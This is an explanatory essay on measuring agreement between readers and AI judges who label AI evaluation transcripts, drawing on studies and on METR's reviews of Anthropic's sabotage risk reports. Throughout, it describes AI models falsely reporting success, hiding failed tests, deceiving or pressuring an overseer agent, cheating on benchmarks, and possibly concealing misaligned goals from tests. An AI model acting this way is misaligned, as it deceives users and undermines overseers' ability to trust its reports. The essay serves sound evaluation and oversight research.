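Suppose two readers label 40 transcripts for false success reports, and a third labels only 20 of them. Of the 20 that all three read, they agree on 16, and in each of the other 4 one reader says "yes" and two say "no". The first two readers agree on 18 of the remaining 20. Of the 100 labels in total, 24 are "yes" and 76 are "no".

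To find the observed disagreement, the coordinator calculates, for each label, the share of other labels on the same transcript that differ from it. The average over all 100 labels is 12%. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 100 differ, which is 2 × (24/100) × (76/99), or about 37%. Alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.37, or about 0.67. The calculation excludes transcripts with only one label, since there is no other label to compare. Rarity is still a problem for alpha, because expected disagreement also shrinks when nearly every label is "no".

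### Why "moderate agreement" means little

Researchers often translate these figures into words. The most common scheme comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, suggested relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. An alpha of 0.67 would therefore be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but barely meet Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

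The labels also don't adjust for how common the behaviour is. Readers who are right 95% of the time have "almost perfect" agreement on a behaviour found in half the transcripts, but only "moderate" agreement on one found in 5% of them.

How the labels are grouped can also change the word used to describe the level of agreement. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that collects evidence of what medical researchers' work has achieved. Two staff members at the University of Illinois Chicago each accepted, edited or rejected the same 507 of the agent's findings about 10 researchers, without seeing each other's answers. The study gives kappa for three groupings of these reviews.

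| Grouping | If one accepts and the other edits | If one edits and the other rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (accept or edit) or reject | Agreement | Disagreement | 0.43 |
| Accept, edit or reject | Disagreement | Disagreement | 0.35 |
| Accept, or change in any way | Disagreement | Agreement | 0.40 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement is "moderate" with the first grouping and "fair" with the other two. Arvan and colleagues prefer the first because an edited finding still enters the record, so accepting and editing differ only by a small correction. Their reason is sensible, and they report all three figures, though only the highest appears in the abstract. A coordinator can avoid suspicion of picking the best result by choosing the grouping in the plan.

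The counts are more informative than any of the three kappas. Both reviewers kept 414 findings, both rejected 31, and they split on 62. Percentage agreement was therefore 88%, but agreement on rejections was only 50%, similar to that between the invented readers of false success reports. Judging by their individual rejection rates, one reviewer rejected about 20 of the 62 split findings and the other rejected about 42.

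A single agreement figure for the whole set hides large differences between types of finding. The agent produced 93 findings about researchers' online profiles and 93 about their grants, and in each group both reviewers kept 80. They both rejected 6 of the remaining 13 profile findings but only 1 of the remaining 13 grant findings. Of all the rejections made by either reviewer, the other reviewer matched 63% for profiles and 14% for grants. Anyone reviewing an AI evaluation from outside should likewise calculate agreement separately for each label in the codebook, because good agreement on refusals could hide poor agreement on deception in a pooled figure.

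How much agreement is enough depends on the finding. If the original evaluator reports that the model never deleted files without permission, one confirmed exception refutes the claim, so every split label needs attention. A claim that the model usually explained its changes could still hold with dozens of split labels. The coordinator can test whether the disagreements matter by resolving all the disputed labels in favour of the finding, then all of them against it, and checking whether the verdict changes. In a small study, the agreement statistic also needs a confidence interval, which may cover several of the verbal bands.

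### Comparing findings that readers write themselves

Reviewers who read without the codebook each write their own list of findings. The coordinator then matches the items on one list with those on the other. Kappa doesn't work here because calculating expected agreement requires a count of the findings that neither reviewer wrote, and nobody can count those.

Suppose the original write-up has 4 findings, a new reader writes 8, and 3 on each list match. Coverage is the share of the original findings that the new reader also made, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of the new reader's findings that match an original one, here 3 of 8, or 38%. The formula for agreement on positive cases can also be used, because it doesn't require the unknown number of possible findings absent from both lists, and it gives 2 × 3 / 12, or 50%.

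All of these figures depend on what counts as a match. Suppose the original evaluator wrote "the model hid the failed test" and the new reader wrote "the closing summary left out an error". Both may refer to the same message, but only "hid" implies intent. The coordinator could match the lists once by the passages they cite and again by what they claim, and report both results. High coverage of passages with low coverage of claims would mean the readers noticed the same events but interpreted them differently. Findings that combine two claims need to be split first, since "the model hid the failure and blamed the user" could otherwise count as a match when only half of it matches. Two people should do the matching separately, without knowing which list came from the original evaluator, and their agreement is also worth reporting.

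Klotzbücher and colleagues used coverage and precision to compare GPT-5.2 Pro's critiques of 14 papers with those of human experts. The model read each paper and listed its main problems, and The Unjournal's managers condensed the problems the experts had raised into lists. An AI judge scored how well each expert item matched the model's items, from 0 to 100%, and a score of at least 30% counted as a match. Coverage and precision varied widely between papers. The model found nearly all the experts' concerns in some papers but missed important ones in others.

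A threshold of 30% is generous because the judge's instructions suggested scores of 40% to 60% for concerns that were related but distinct, so those would count as matches. *Results*, a chapter of the project's online version, describes a stricter measure called weighted coverage, which is the average match score with unmatched items counted as zero. If five human items scored 90%, 60%, 40%, 35% and 0%, coverage would be 80% but weighted coverage only 45%. The 80% alone would make the lists look far more similar than they are.

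The judge was GPT-5.2 Pro, which also wrote one of the lists, so it might too readily match problems described in its own style. Klotzbücher and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge may give too much or too little credit, and were having people check the matches. They described the preliminary results as consistent with the judge's scores.

Precision here measures the share of the model's items that match an item on the human list, although the project sometimes describes it as the share that are substantive. The two can differ greatly, so low precision is easy to misread. *Results* points out that the managers' list contained only the concerns they considered most important, so the model could lose precision for a problem that one of the experts had raised. A new reader of transcripts could also lose precision by noticing something real that the original evaluator missed. Klotzbücher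 and colleagues are therefore right not to treat the human reviews as ground truth, and someone has to check the unmatched items against the transcripts before treating them as mistakes.

Software can also compare the wording. Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues, who study language models that find themes in qualitative data, report cosine similarity alongside Cohen's kappa. Software calculates cosine similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This is fast and gives the same answer every time. But "the model told the user about the failure" and "the model did not tell the user about the failure" can get a high similarity score because they share a topic and most of their words. Similarity is therefore safer as a way to suggest matches for a person to confirm.

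None of these methods corrects for chance. A reader who writes 40 vague findings, such as "the model was sometimes unclear", will match much of almost any list. To estimate how much of the coverage comes from vagueness, the coordinator can match the reader's list against a write-up of a different evaluation. If the list covers 60% of the right write-up and 50% of the wrong one, most of the matches are probably too general to be good evidence of agreement.

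### Agreement and correctness

When a question has one right answer and two readers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The readers who disagreed on 10 of the 100 transcripts therefore made at least 10 errors between them. They could also have been wrong on any or all of the 90 where they agreed, because both could have given the same wrong answer.

In the invented evaluation, the model falsely claimed success in 9 runs. Suppose two readers count any false success report as deception. They flag the same 9 runs, so kappa is 1. But if the model had misread the test output in 4 of those runs, 4 of each reader's labels are wrong. A third reader using the same rule would agree with them and make the same 4 errors.

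Rewriting a codebook to increase agreement can raise kappa but make the label a worse measure of what the evaluator wanted to know. For example, if "misled the user" becomes "wrote 'all tests pass' after a failed test", readers will agree more because they only have to look for a phrase. But they will miss a model that hides the failure in different words, and they will flag one that made an honest mistake.

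To grade the work of coding agents, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, refined the descriptions of each score until human annotators agreed closely, and had a third annotator set the final scores. They tested separately whether the rubric reflects what users value and whether AI judges agree with the human scores. As further evidence for the rubric, they gave models feedback based on it and let them revise their work. Scores rose by an average of 10 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and software. The gain shows that the models could act on the feedback. But because they graded the revisions with the same rubric, scores would probably have risen even if the rubric rewarded some things users don't care about.

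A stronger test uses cases where the coordinator knows the answer. In a review of deception, the coordinator could add transcripts in which the software cut off an error message before it reached the model, while the log kept the full text. The model can't have concealed a failure it had no way of knowing about. Readers who only check the log for an error message will all agree, wrongly, that these transcripts show deception.

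## Why careful readers of the same transcript reach different findings

A low kappa shows that readers disagree, but not why. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, looked for the reasons after testing whether one AI agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another. In a typical test, one agent asked another, acting as its overseer, to approve a proposal that deserved rejection. An AI judge labelled the transcripts, and 247 paid annotators checked its work on 300 of them. Fifty-three of the 300 had two annotators.

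In Part 1, annotators saw only the conversation and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had made a threat. In Part 2, they saw the passages the judge had flagged and the labels it had given them, and said whether each label was correct.

| | Questions that two annotators answered | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 198 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Part 2 | 397 | 76% | 0.14 |

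Kappa is lower in Part 2, despite the higher agreement, because annotators accepted about 81% of the judge's labels and so would agree with each other about 69% of the time by chance alone.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from careless reading, since the annotators were not experts and some transcripts took 40 minutes. But when Smith and colleagues examined 48 cases in which annotators had disagreed with the judge, they attributed 12 to errors by the judge and almost all the others to ambiguous rules. They gave priority to cases that both annotators had rejected, so these proportions may not hold for disagreements in general.

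### Rules that leave cases open

One Part 1 question asked whether the agent had offered "at any point" to change its proposal. The judge took those words literally and counted offers made at any time. The annotators, working separately, consistently stopped counting once the overseer had rejected the proposal. Smith and colleagues presume that the annotators did not see a later concession as a change to the proposal under review. In ordinary life a rejection often ends the matter, but in these tests the agent could keep arguing and still win approval.

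Suppose the overseer rejects a proposal, and the agent then offers to remove the risky component if the overseer will reconsider. The judge would answer yes, but the annotators would answer no. The notes under the question added another cut-off, which excluded offers made after the agent had accepted the rejection. Readers had to distinguish the overseer's rejection from the agent's acceptance of it, even though the question began with "at any point". Annotators confirmed only 38% of the judge's flags on this question. Their agreement with each other was also barely above chance (a kappa of 0.09 on 39 transcripts), so the cut-off can't have been the only difficulty.

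A codebook's examples can also conflict with its definitions. For three persuasion techniques, the examples in the judge's instructions were somewhat broader than the definitions. The judge tended to follow the examples, while annotators, who saw both, tended to follow the definitions. One technique, "commitment", meant getting the overseer to agree to something small and then presenting the real request as a similar step. The judge also applied this label to statements such as "you already classified ...", which refer to an earlier decision by the overseer but don't follow a small request.

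Other rules describe the behaviour clearly but don't say how much of it is needed for the label to apply. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts of AI agents working together, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.40. The paper attributes this low agreement to how much the label depends on each reader's threshold. For example, one reader might count a rounded figure as invented, while another counts only figures with no source.

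### Context the evaluator never wrote down

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from published sources alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The written accounts left out things that the original builders knew but could not put into words, or had not realised were important.

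An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model may know things that an outside reviewer doesn't. For example, the model may end nearly every job with "All done!", whatever happened, or the test tool may falsely report a failure the first time it runs. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read an ordinary sign-off as a lie. The evaluator could have written both facts down, but may have stopped noticing them. A sense that a phrase is unusual for the model is harder to write down.

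In an audit of 104 transcripts, Smith and colleagues found that 23% of the judge's flags for false claims were wrong. Some of the flagged agents were passing on text that a tool had returned, repeating a document they had received, or stating a role that their instructions had assigned. These statements can look like lies to a reader who doesn't consider what the agent had been told. Smith and colleagues then removed five common types of mistaken flag from the whole dataset, eliminating 5,843 of 91,114 findings.

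### Probing guided by hunches

In some qualitative evaluations, the evaluator chooses each prompt in response to the model's last answer. The transcript contains the prompts but not the reasons for them. Suppose that after the program repair, the evaluator asks, "Are you sure about the last test?" and the model admits the failure. If the evaluator asks this after every job, the admission suggests that a routine question is enough to get the truth. If the evaluator asked because they had seen the error message, the model may have admitted only what it thought the user already knew. Reviewers who guess different reasons for the question will disagree about how honest the model was, and they can't learn from the records how it would have answered a more neutral question.

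Interview research has the same problem. Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023), in *Different Researchers, Different Results?*, had students interview people about whether computer security advice was effective, realistic and trustworthy. Interviewees had trouble understanding "effective", and the students had trouble explaining it. When teams analysed the transcripts, their analyses had less in common on effectiveness than on the other two topics. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that the confusion in the interviews may have been the cause.

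### Motive inferred from visible reasoning

Readers often judge a model's motive from its visible reasoning, which can omit what produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a hint added to a test question changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Readers of newer models' reasoning face the same uncertainty. Two readers can therefore understand the same passage correctly and still disagree about motive. One may take "the user will want good news" as the reason for a false report, while the other treats it as text that happened to come before the report.

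Reasoning text makes less difference when the label concerns what a model did. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested whether instructions to pursue profit make models behave worse, using AI judges to label how permissive the models were in 3,600 trials. When the judges labelled the trials again with the reasoning hidden, 94% of the labels stayed the same, and the measured effect of the profit instructions went from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. About 216 labels still changed, though, so a finding about a single transcript could depend on whether the judge saw the reasoning. Labels for motive would probably change more often.

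Asking the model doesn't settle whether a false claim was deliberate. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false at the time. In the oversight tests where they had told agents to persuade without lying, 57% of transcripts contained a false claim, and in 18% there was a false claim and the agent admitted making false statements. Smith and colleagues suggest treating the admitted claims as a lower bound on deliberate deception and the rest as an upper bound on honest error. Two readers could therefore report deception rates of 18% and 57% from the same transcripts, depending on how much they trust a model that admits nothing.

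The lower bound isn't reliable either. In 2,768 transcripts across the study, the agent admitted to a falsehood although the judge had flagged none. When Smith and colleagues had these statements rechecked, only 795 of the transcripts had an admission that named a verifiable falsehood. Some of the others may involve misleading claims that nobody could check, but models also seem to confess to things they haven't done.

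### What happens when many people analyse the same material

In the 1940s, a committee of the US Social Science Research Council made an early attempt to reproduce qualitative findings from records. It had researchers re-examine the personal documents behind Robert Angell's study of families in the Great Depression, using his own classification scheme. According to *Desert island data* (Dean, Furness and colleagues, 2017), one examination found that Angell's analysis matched his conclusions in only 32% of cases. The researchers concluded that a "personal equation" had affected the classification. But the 32% is not simply an error rate, because Angell had said that he relied on theory as well as on the documents, and someone with a different theory might have reached different concepts that worked equally well.

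Readers disagree in a different way when they have no scheme to follow. In 1997, Armstrong et al. asked six researchers to identify the themes in one focus-group transcript. The researchers largely agreed on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently. Dean and colleagues gave six researchers, themselves included, transcripts of three radio interviews with comedians from working-class backgrounds, and asked them only to analyse the transcripts. Four of the six wrote about class, one studied how the presenter introduced her guests, and one treated the programme as a ritual that confirms people's celebrity. A psychologist on the team said it hadn't occurred to him to look at the programme that way, because he "was looking at the person".

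These analyses differ but mostly don't contradict each other. When the six met, they often said they had noticed the same anecdotes. They also knew from the start that the project was about differences of interpretation, which may have encouraged them to find some. A reviewer of an AI evaluation usually asks a narrower question, such as what the model wrote to the user about its last check, which rules out much of this variety.

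Ortloff and colleagues' study is the best evidence on how much a narrower question helps. In it, 65 students and 7 researchers worked mainly in pairs. Some analysed the interviews about security advice, and others sorted short survey answers, each containing a piece of advice. Each pair wrote a codebook together, and then its members labelled material separately.

| | Interviews | Short survey answers |
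|---|---|---|
| Median agreement within a pair | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Lowest and highest | 0.16 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.97 |
| What most groups shared | The main topics, but few finer concepts | The main categories and many specific pieces of advice |

Part of the gap comes from how agreement was measured. In the interviews, each reader also had to choose where a labelled passage began and ended, and two passages counted as matching only if they overlapped by at least 85%. The research questions given to everyone already included the main topics, so agreement on those is less impressive than it looks. Experience helped only in some respects. The researchers' final analyses resembled each other more than the students' did, but agreement within pairs of researchers was in the same range as within pairs of students.

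Discussion between readers changes what they find. On average, 35% of the concepts in a team's final analysis of the interviews were in none of its members' initial codebooks. Discussion helps readers discover things, but it makes it hard to tell whether either reader would have reached the finding alone. A few pairs had near-perfect agreement on the first two interviews because they had adopted each other's labels. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* argues that unequal power and pressure to align can also discourage dissent.

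Separate teams sometimes reach similar interpretations even under different protocols, as three teams did when coding interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). The paper counts this as strong evidence for the themes all three identified. But it gives no agreement figure, on the grounds that such figures are contested in this kind of research, so readers can't tell how similar the interpretations were.

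### Which disagreements better documentation can prevent

| Cause | What documentation can fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open rules | Cases that a clearer definition, cut-off or example would settle | New borderline cases, and disputes about where the threshold should be |
| Unwritten context | Facts the evaluator can state, such as a tool's usual false alarms | Skills and impressions the evaluator can't put into words |
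| Hunches | The reason for each prompt, if the evaluator noted it at the time | The answers to questions nobody asked |
| Inferred motive | What the evaluator counted as evidence of intent | Whether the reasoning text reflects what caused the action |
| Analytic freedom | Readers answering different questions | Different views of what in the transcript matters |

Clearer rules are probably the easiest improvement, since ambiguity explained most of the disagreements that Smith and colleagues examined. But readers can still disagree when they share a codebook. In Ortloff and colleagues' study, each pair wrote its codebook together and could discuss it, which is more help than an outsider gets from a document. Even so, median agreement on the interviews was only 0.41. Most of the pairs were beginners, though the researchers did little better.

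### How an AI judge works

Evaluators increasingly use AI judges because these judges can read thousands of transcripts without getting tired. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a judge that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built to find models cheating on benchmarks. Each prompt contains the whole transcript, a rubric with categories of cheating, and examples to include and exclude. It also contains the task's original score and intended solution, which give the judge some of the context a human expert would have. Three models read each transcript and, for every category that applies, return a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

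The original score helps find cheating, because CAISI is looking for tasks that were solved by an unintended route. But in a reproduction, the judge should not receive the original evaluator's label, for the same reason that a blind human reader should not.

Developers then compare the judge's labels with those of human readers and revise the prompt where the two differ. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes this design and validation as an iterative loop. Each pass fits the judge more closely to the transcripts used to develop it, so the final test needs held-out transcripts, which nobody used to write or revise the prompt, and enough positive cases among them. If 100 held-out transcripts contain 10 cases of deception and the judge finds 9, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

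Even a good agreement figure can hide a consistent bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that flatter or agree with users when they shouldn't, three people labelled 299 items without seeing the judge's labels, and the kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.84. The judge flagged all 131 items that the majority had labelled as inappropriate agreement, plus 24 others. Every disagreement was therefore in the same direction, and the judge's rate was 52% compared with the human rate of 44%.

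### Consistent judges and correct judges

Rerunning that judge would not show which of the 24 extra flags were wrong, because its runs could agree perfectly and all contain the same mistakes. A rerun is still useful for finding transcripts whose labels change between runs, since their original labels were partly due to chance.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of transcripts. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is wrong 10% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company share errors especially often, but accurate models also tend to share errors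 when they come from different companies. CAISI's use of three models is sensible, but their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent readers.

Comparing a judge with people is complicated when the people disagree. In Part 1 of Smith and colleagues' study, annotators agreed with the judge 75% of the time but with each other only 68% of the time. This could happen if the judge were more accurate than the annotators. Suppose each question has a right answer, and everyone's errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two annotators who are each right with probability *p* then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 68% when *p* is 0.8. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time to agree with the judge 75% of the time, the judge would have to be right about 92% of the time.

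But the annotators' errors were not independent, because they shared a reading of "at any point" that differed from the judge's. Who made the errors therefore depends on which reading is taken as correct. Taking the majority of several readers evens out differences between their thresholds, but it doesn't correct a threshold they share. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the kappa between the judge and the majority of the four experts was 0.71 on invented values, well above the 0.40 among the experts. That supports using the judge in place of a panel of similar experts, but it doesn't show that the panel's threshold was right.

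The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a way to find out where a judge and human readers differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as depending on who graded the item and on properties of the item, such as its length or the model that wrote it. For a yes-or-no label, a simple version would be:

log-odds of a flag = *a* + *b* × (AI judge) + *c* × (long transcript) + *d* × (AI judge and long transcript)

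Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose human readers flag 10% of transcripts whatever their length, while the judge flags 10% of short ones and 20% of long ones. Then *b* and *c* are zero and *d* is about 0.8, so the judge differs from people only on long transcripts. The method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each term, which guards against reading too much into a small sample. It only measures how the judge differs from people, so someone still has to read the long transcripts to see whether the judge or the people are right.

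### AI judges and interpretive work

Judges seem to do worse when the task is to say what someone meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) divided interviews with eight mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts and had five models each write a one-sentence interpretation of every excerpt. An AI judge rated all 3,560 sentences, and four trained people rated a sample of 60, with three of them reading each sentence.

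The human ratings were noisy. Han and colleagues measured their reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It was 0.49 to 0.55 for one person's ratings and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. A validation that uses a single human reader would therefore compare the judge with ratings in which about half the variation is noise.

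When Han and colleagues ranked the five models by average score, the rank correlation between the judge and the people was 0.60, which is not statistically significant with only five models (p = 0.28). Individual cases are more informative. A model interpreted the excerpt "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" as astonishment. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information that was "not explicitly stated". Another excerpt was little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave that interpretation 2.22 and the judge gave it 5.

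The judge thus penalised inferences that people thought were right and sometimes rewarded sentences that stayed on topic but missed the meaning. In an AI evaluation, a judge like this might confirm that a model wrote "all tests pass" but reject the label "misled" because the model never said it intended to mislead. Han and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with general-purpose criteria such as faithfulness and correctness, so a newer judge with a codebook written for the task may do better.

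Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models and leaving finer comparisons to people. Their evidence is thin. The judge and the people put the same two models at the bottom, but with five models, that agreement would happen by chance one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also frequently stopped in the middle of a sentence, which is an easy fault to spot.

### How suggested labels influence human readers

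To save time, evaluators sometimes show human readers the judge's label and ask them to correct it. A column in the Hindustan Times describes a controlled experiment, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't make the crowdworkers faster, but did make them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the same model against those labels, its performance appeared to improve.

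This effect can be large. Suppose a judge's labels match those of independent readers on 75% of transcripts. If readers who see the judge's labels adopt them in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, measured agreement rises to 87.5%, although the judge hasn't changed.

In Part 2 of Smith and colleagues' study, annotators saw each of the judge's labels before deciding whether it was correct, which could have influenced their decisions. When two annotators agreed with each other, they agreed with the judge 94% of the time in Part 2 and 84% of the time in Part 1, where the judge's labels were hidden. Suggestion may account for some of that difference, but the two parts also asked different questions. Annotators in Part 2 saw only passages that the judge had flagged, so their answers don't measure what it missed.

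Readers of a review need to know whether the people who validated a judge had seen its labels. Published work often omits even more basic facts. According to the same column, more than half of the 284 papers in an analysis of work on evaluating long texts did not report whether their human reviewers agreed.

The simplest protection is to collect the human labels before anyone sees the judge's labels, as in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and *The Collaboration Tax*. If there isn't time for people to read everything unaided, the coordinator can hide the judge's labels on a random half of the transcripts. If people agree with the judge much more often when they can see its labels, those labels are influencing them, and only the human labels from the half where they were hidden should count as validation.

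## What outside reviews of real evaluations have shown

Outsiders have examined several evaluations of frontier models, but each case differs from a reproduction in some way. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's written arguments about the risks of its models, and Anthropic answered questions during the reviews. METR and Redwood Research also read the transcripts of an incident at OpenAI, but had no earlier findings to test. Two other teams looked for faults in the same benchmark, and the later team learned of the earlier one only after finishing its own work.

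### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic uses test results, observed behaviour and facts about training to argue that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviewed three of these arguments. Two concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, and the third concerns models that automate scientific research. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time, but they grew less satisfied with the arguments.

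| Subject and date of review | Level of risk | Strength of Anthropic's argument | Evidence from outside the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Agreed that it was very low | Mostly adequate | Experience with earlier models |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak | The reviewers' own tests, and weeks of public use |
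| Research automated by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Agreed that it was very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion | The reviewers' own tests, and months of public use |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of its internal review. It also shared sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. Because the reviewers had only a sample of the test data, they mostly judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, rather than relabelling the underlying transcripts.

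They also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions about how it had built and trained the models. One was that training had not directly penalised the models for writing reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. A model penalised for writing down deceptive plans may stop writing them down but still act on them, so a reader learns little from their absence in a transcript. Even a complete transcript doesn't record whether the model was trained this way.

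Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the visible reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only an evidence package containing the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

To check the answers, the reviewers asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let the reviewers contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. Blind interviews are a good check, but one interview is too few to rule out much.

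The reviewers could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown. The public version of the report omitted these estimates, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered the omissions justified but said they were the only redactions material to its assessment. It relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1, so the public cannot fully check that judgment.

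Anthropic also revised the report during the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. The revisions probably improved the report, but readers can't see the original version, so they can't judge how sound it was before the revisions. For the later reports, METR published one review of the text it originally received and another that took account of revisions. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original text.

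### What private correspondence changed

METR's reviewers asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks several places where a private answer from Anthropic changed the assessment.

| Reviewers' initial concern | Anthropic's private answer | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks might reward a model for seeking power | Details of an automated scan of the tasks and of human checks | Significant issue became a minor one |
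| The report did not explain why the model refused less safety research than earlier models | Some information about the cause | Issue removed |
| Anthropic could have checked its transcripts for open reasoning about cheating | The models do generally reason about it | Issue removed |
| The model did well at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed | The experiment had flaws, and the true performance was probably lower | Slightly less worry about this result, slightly more about the other experiments |

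Anyone with the right transcripts could have checked the answer about cheating. The reviewers had suggested that Anthropic analyse those transcripts, and they dropped this minor issue when Anthropic told them what the transcripts contained. The flawed experiment is more worrying for readers of the public documents, who had a published score and no indication that it was probably too high. An outsider might have been able to find the flaws from the logs, but that depends on what the flaws were, and the review doesn't describe them.

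Other doubts came from evidence outside Anthropic's records. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. METR also pointed to deceptive behaviour in outside tests. The reviewers thought Anthropic's own assessment might have missed further problems, partly because models may recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. They therefore marked themselves "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment. Rereading Anthropic's transcripts more carefully would not have resolved this, because the doubt was about behaviour the tests might not have elicited.

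The reviewers also said they would have been less confident in their overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That record is good evidence about risk, but a reviewer working before release would not have it.

### When the conclusion survives but the argument does not

The gap between the risk and the argument was widest in the section on automated research. Anthropic treated the ability to fully automate AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 lacked this ability and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, whose central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level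 researcher within three months.

In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

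The survey had several weaknesses. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether to rule out a higher level of risk, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

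Three of those employees had said that the model was likely to reach the threshold within three months, and the other two that it already could. After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with the reviewers, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

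If the evidence package had included the 16 original forms and the follow-up messages, a stranger could have recounted the answers in a few minutes and found this mistake. The messages would also have helped reviewers judge whether the follow-up pressured employees to change their minds, which is harder to determine. The reviewers received only summaries of those conversations. They saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, but they couldn't assess how the questions were worded.

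The updated review omits a minor complaint about a missing word. It also omits the miscounting, because the reviewers expected Anthropic to correct it. It keeps the main criticism that the evidence in the report was inadequate, though METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Correcting the count fixed an observation but left the inference from the survey to the conclusion weak. The reviewers also argued that AI could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it, an objection that no change to the survey figures would address.

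A reviewer should give separate verdicts on whether the conclusion is right and whether the package establishes it. The second verdict is the relevant one for testing documentation, and here it was negative. If a newspaper had reported only that outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the risk, the report would have been true, but readers would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's case had passed its review.

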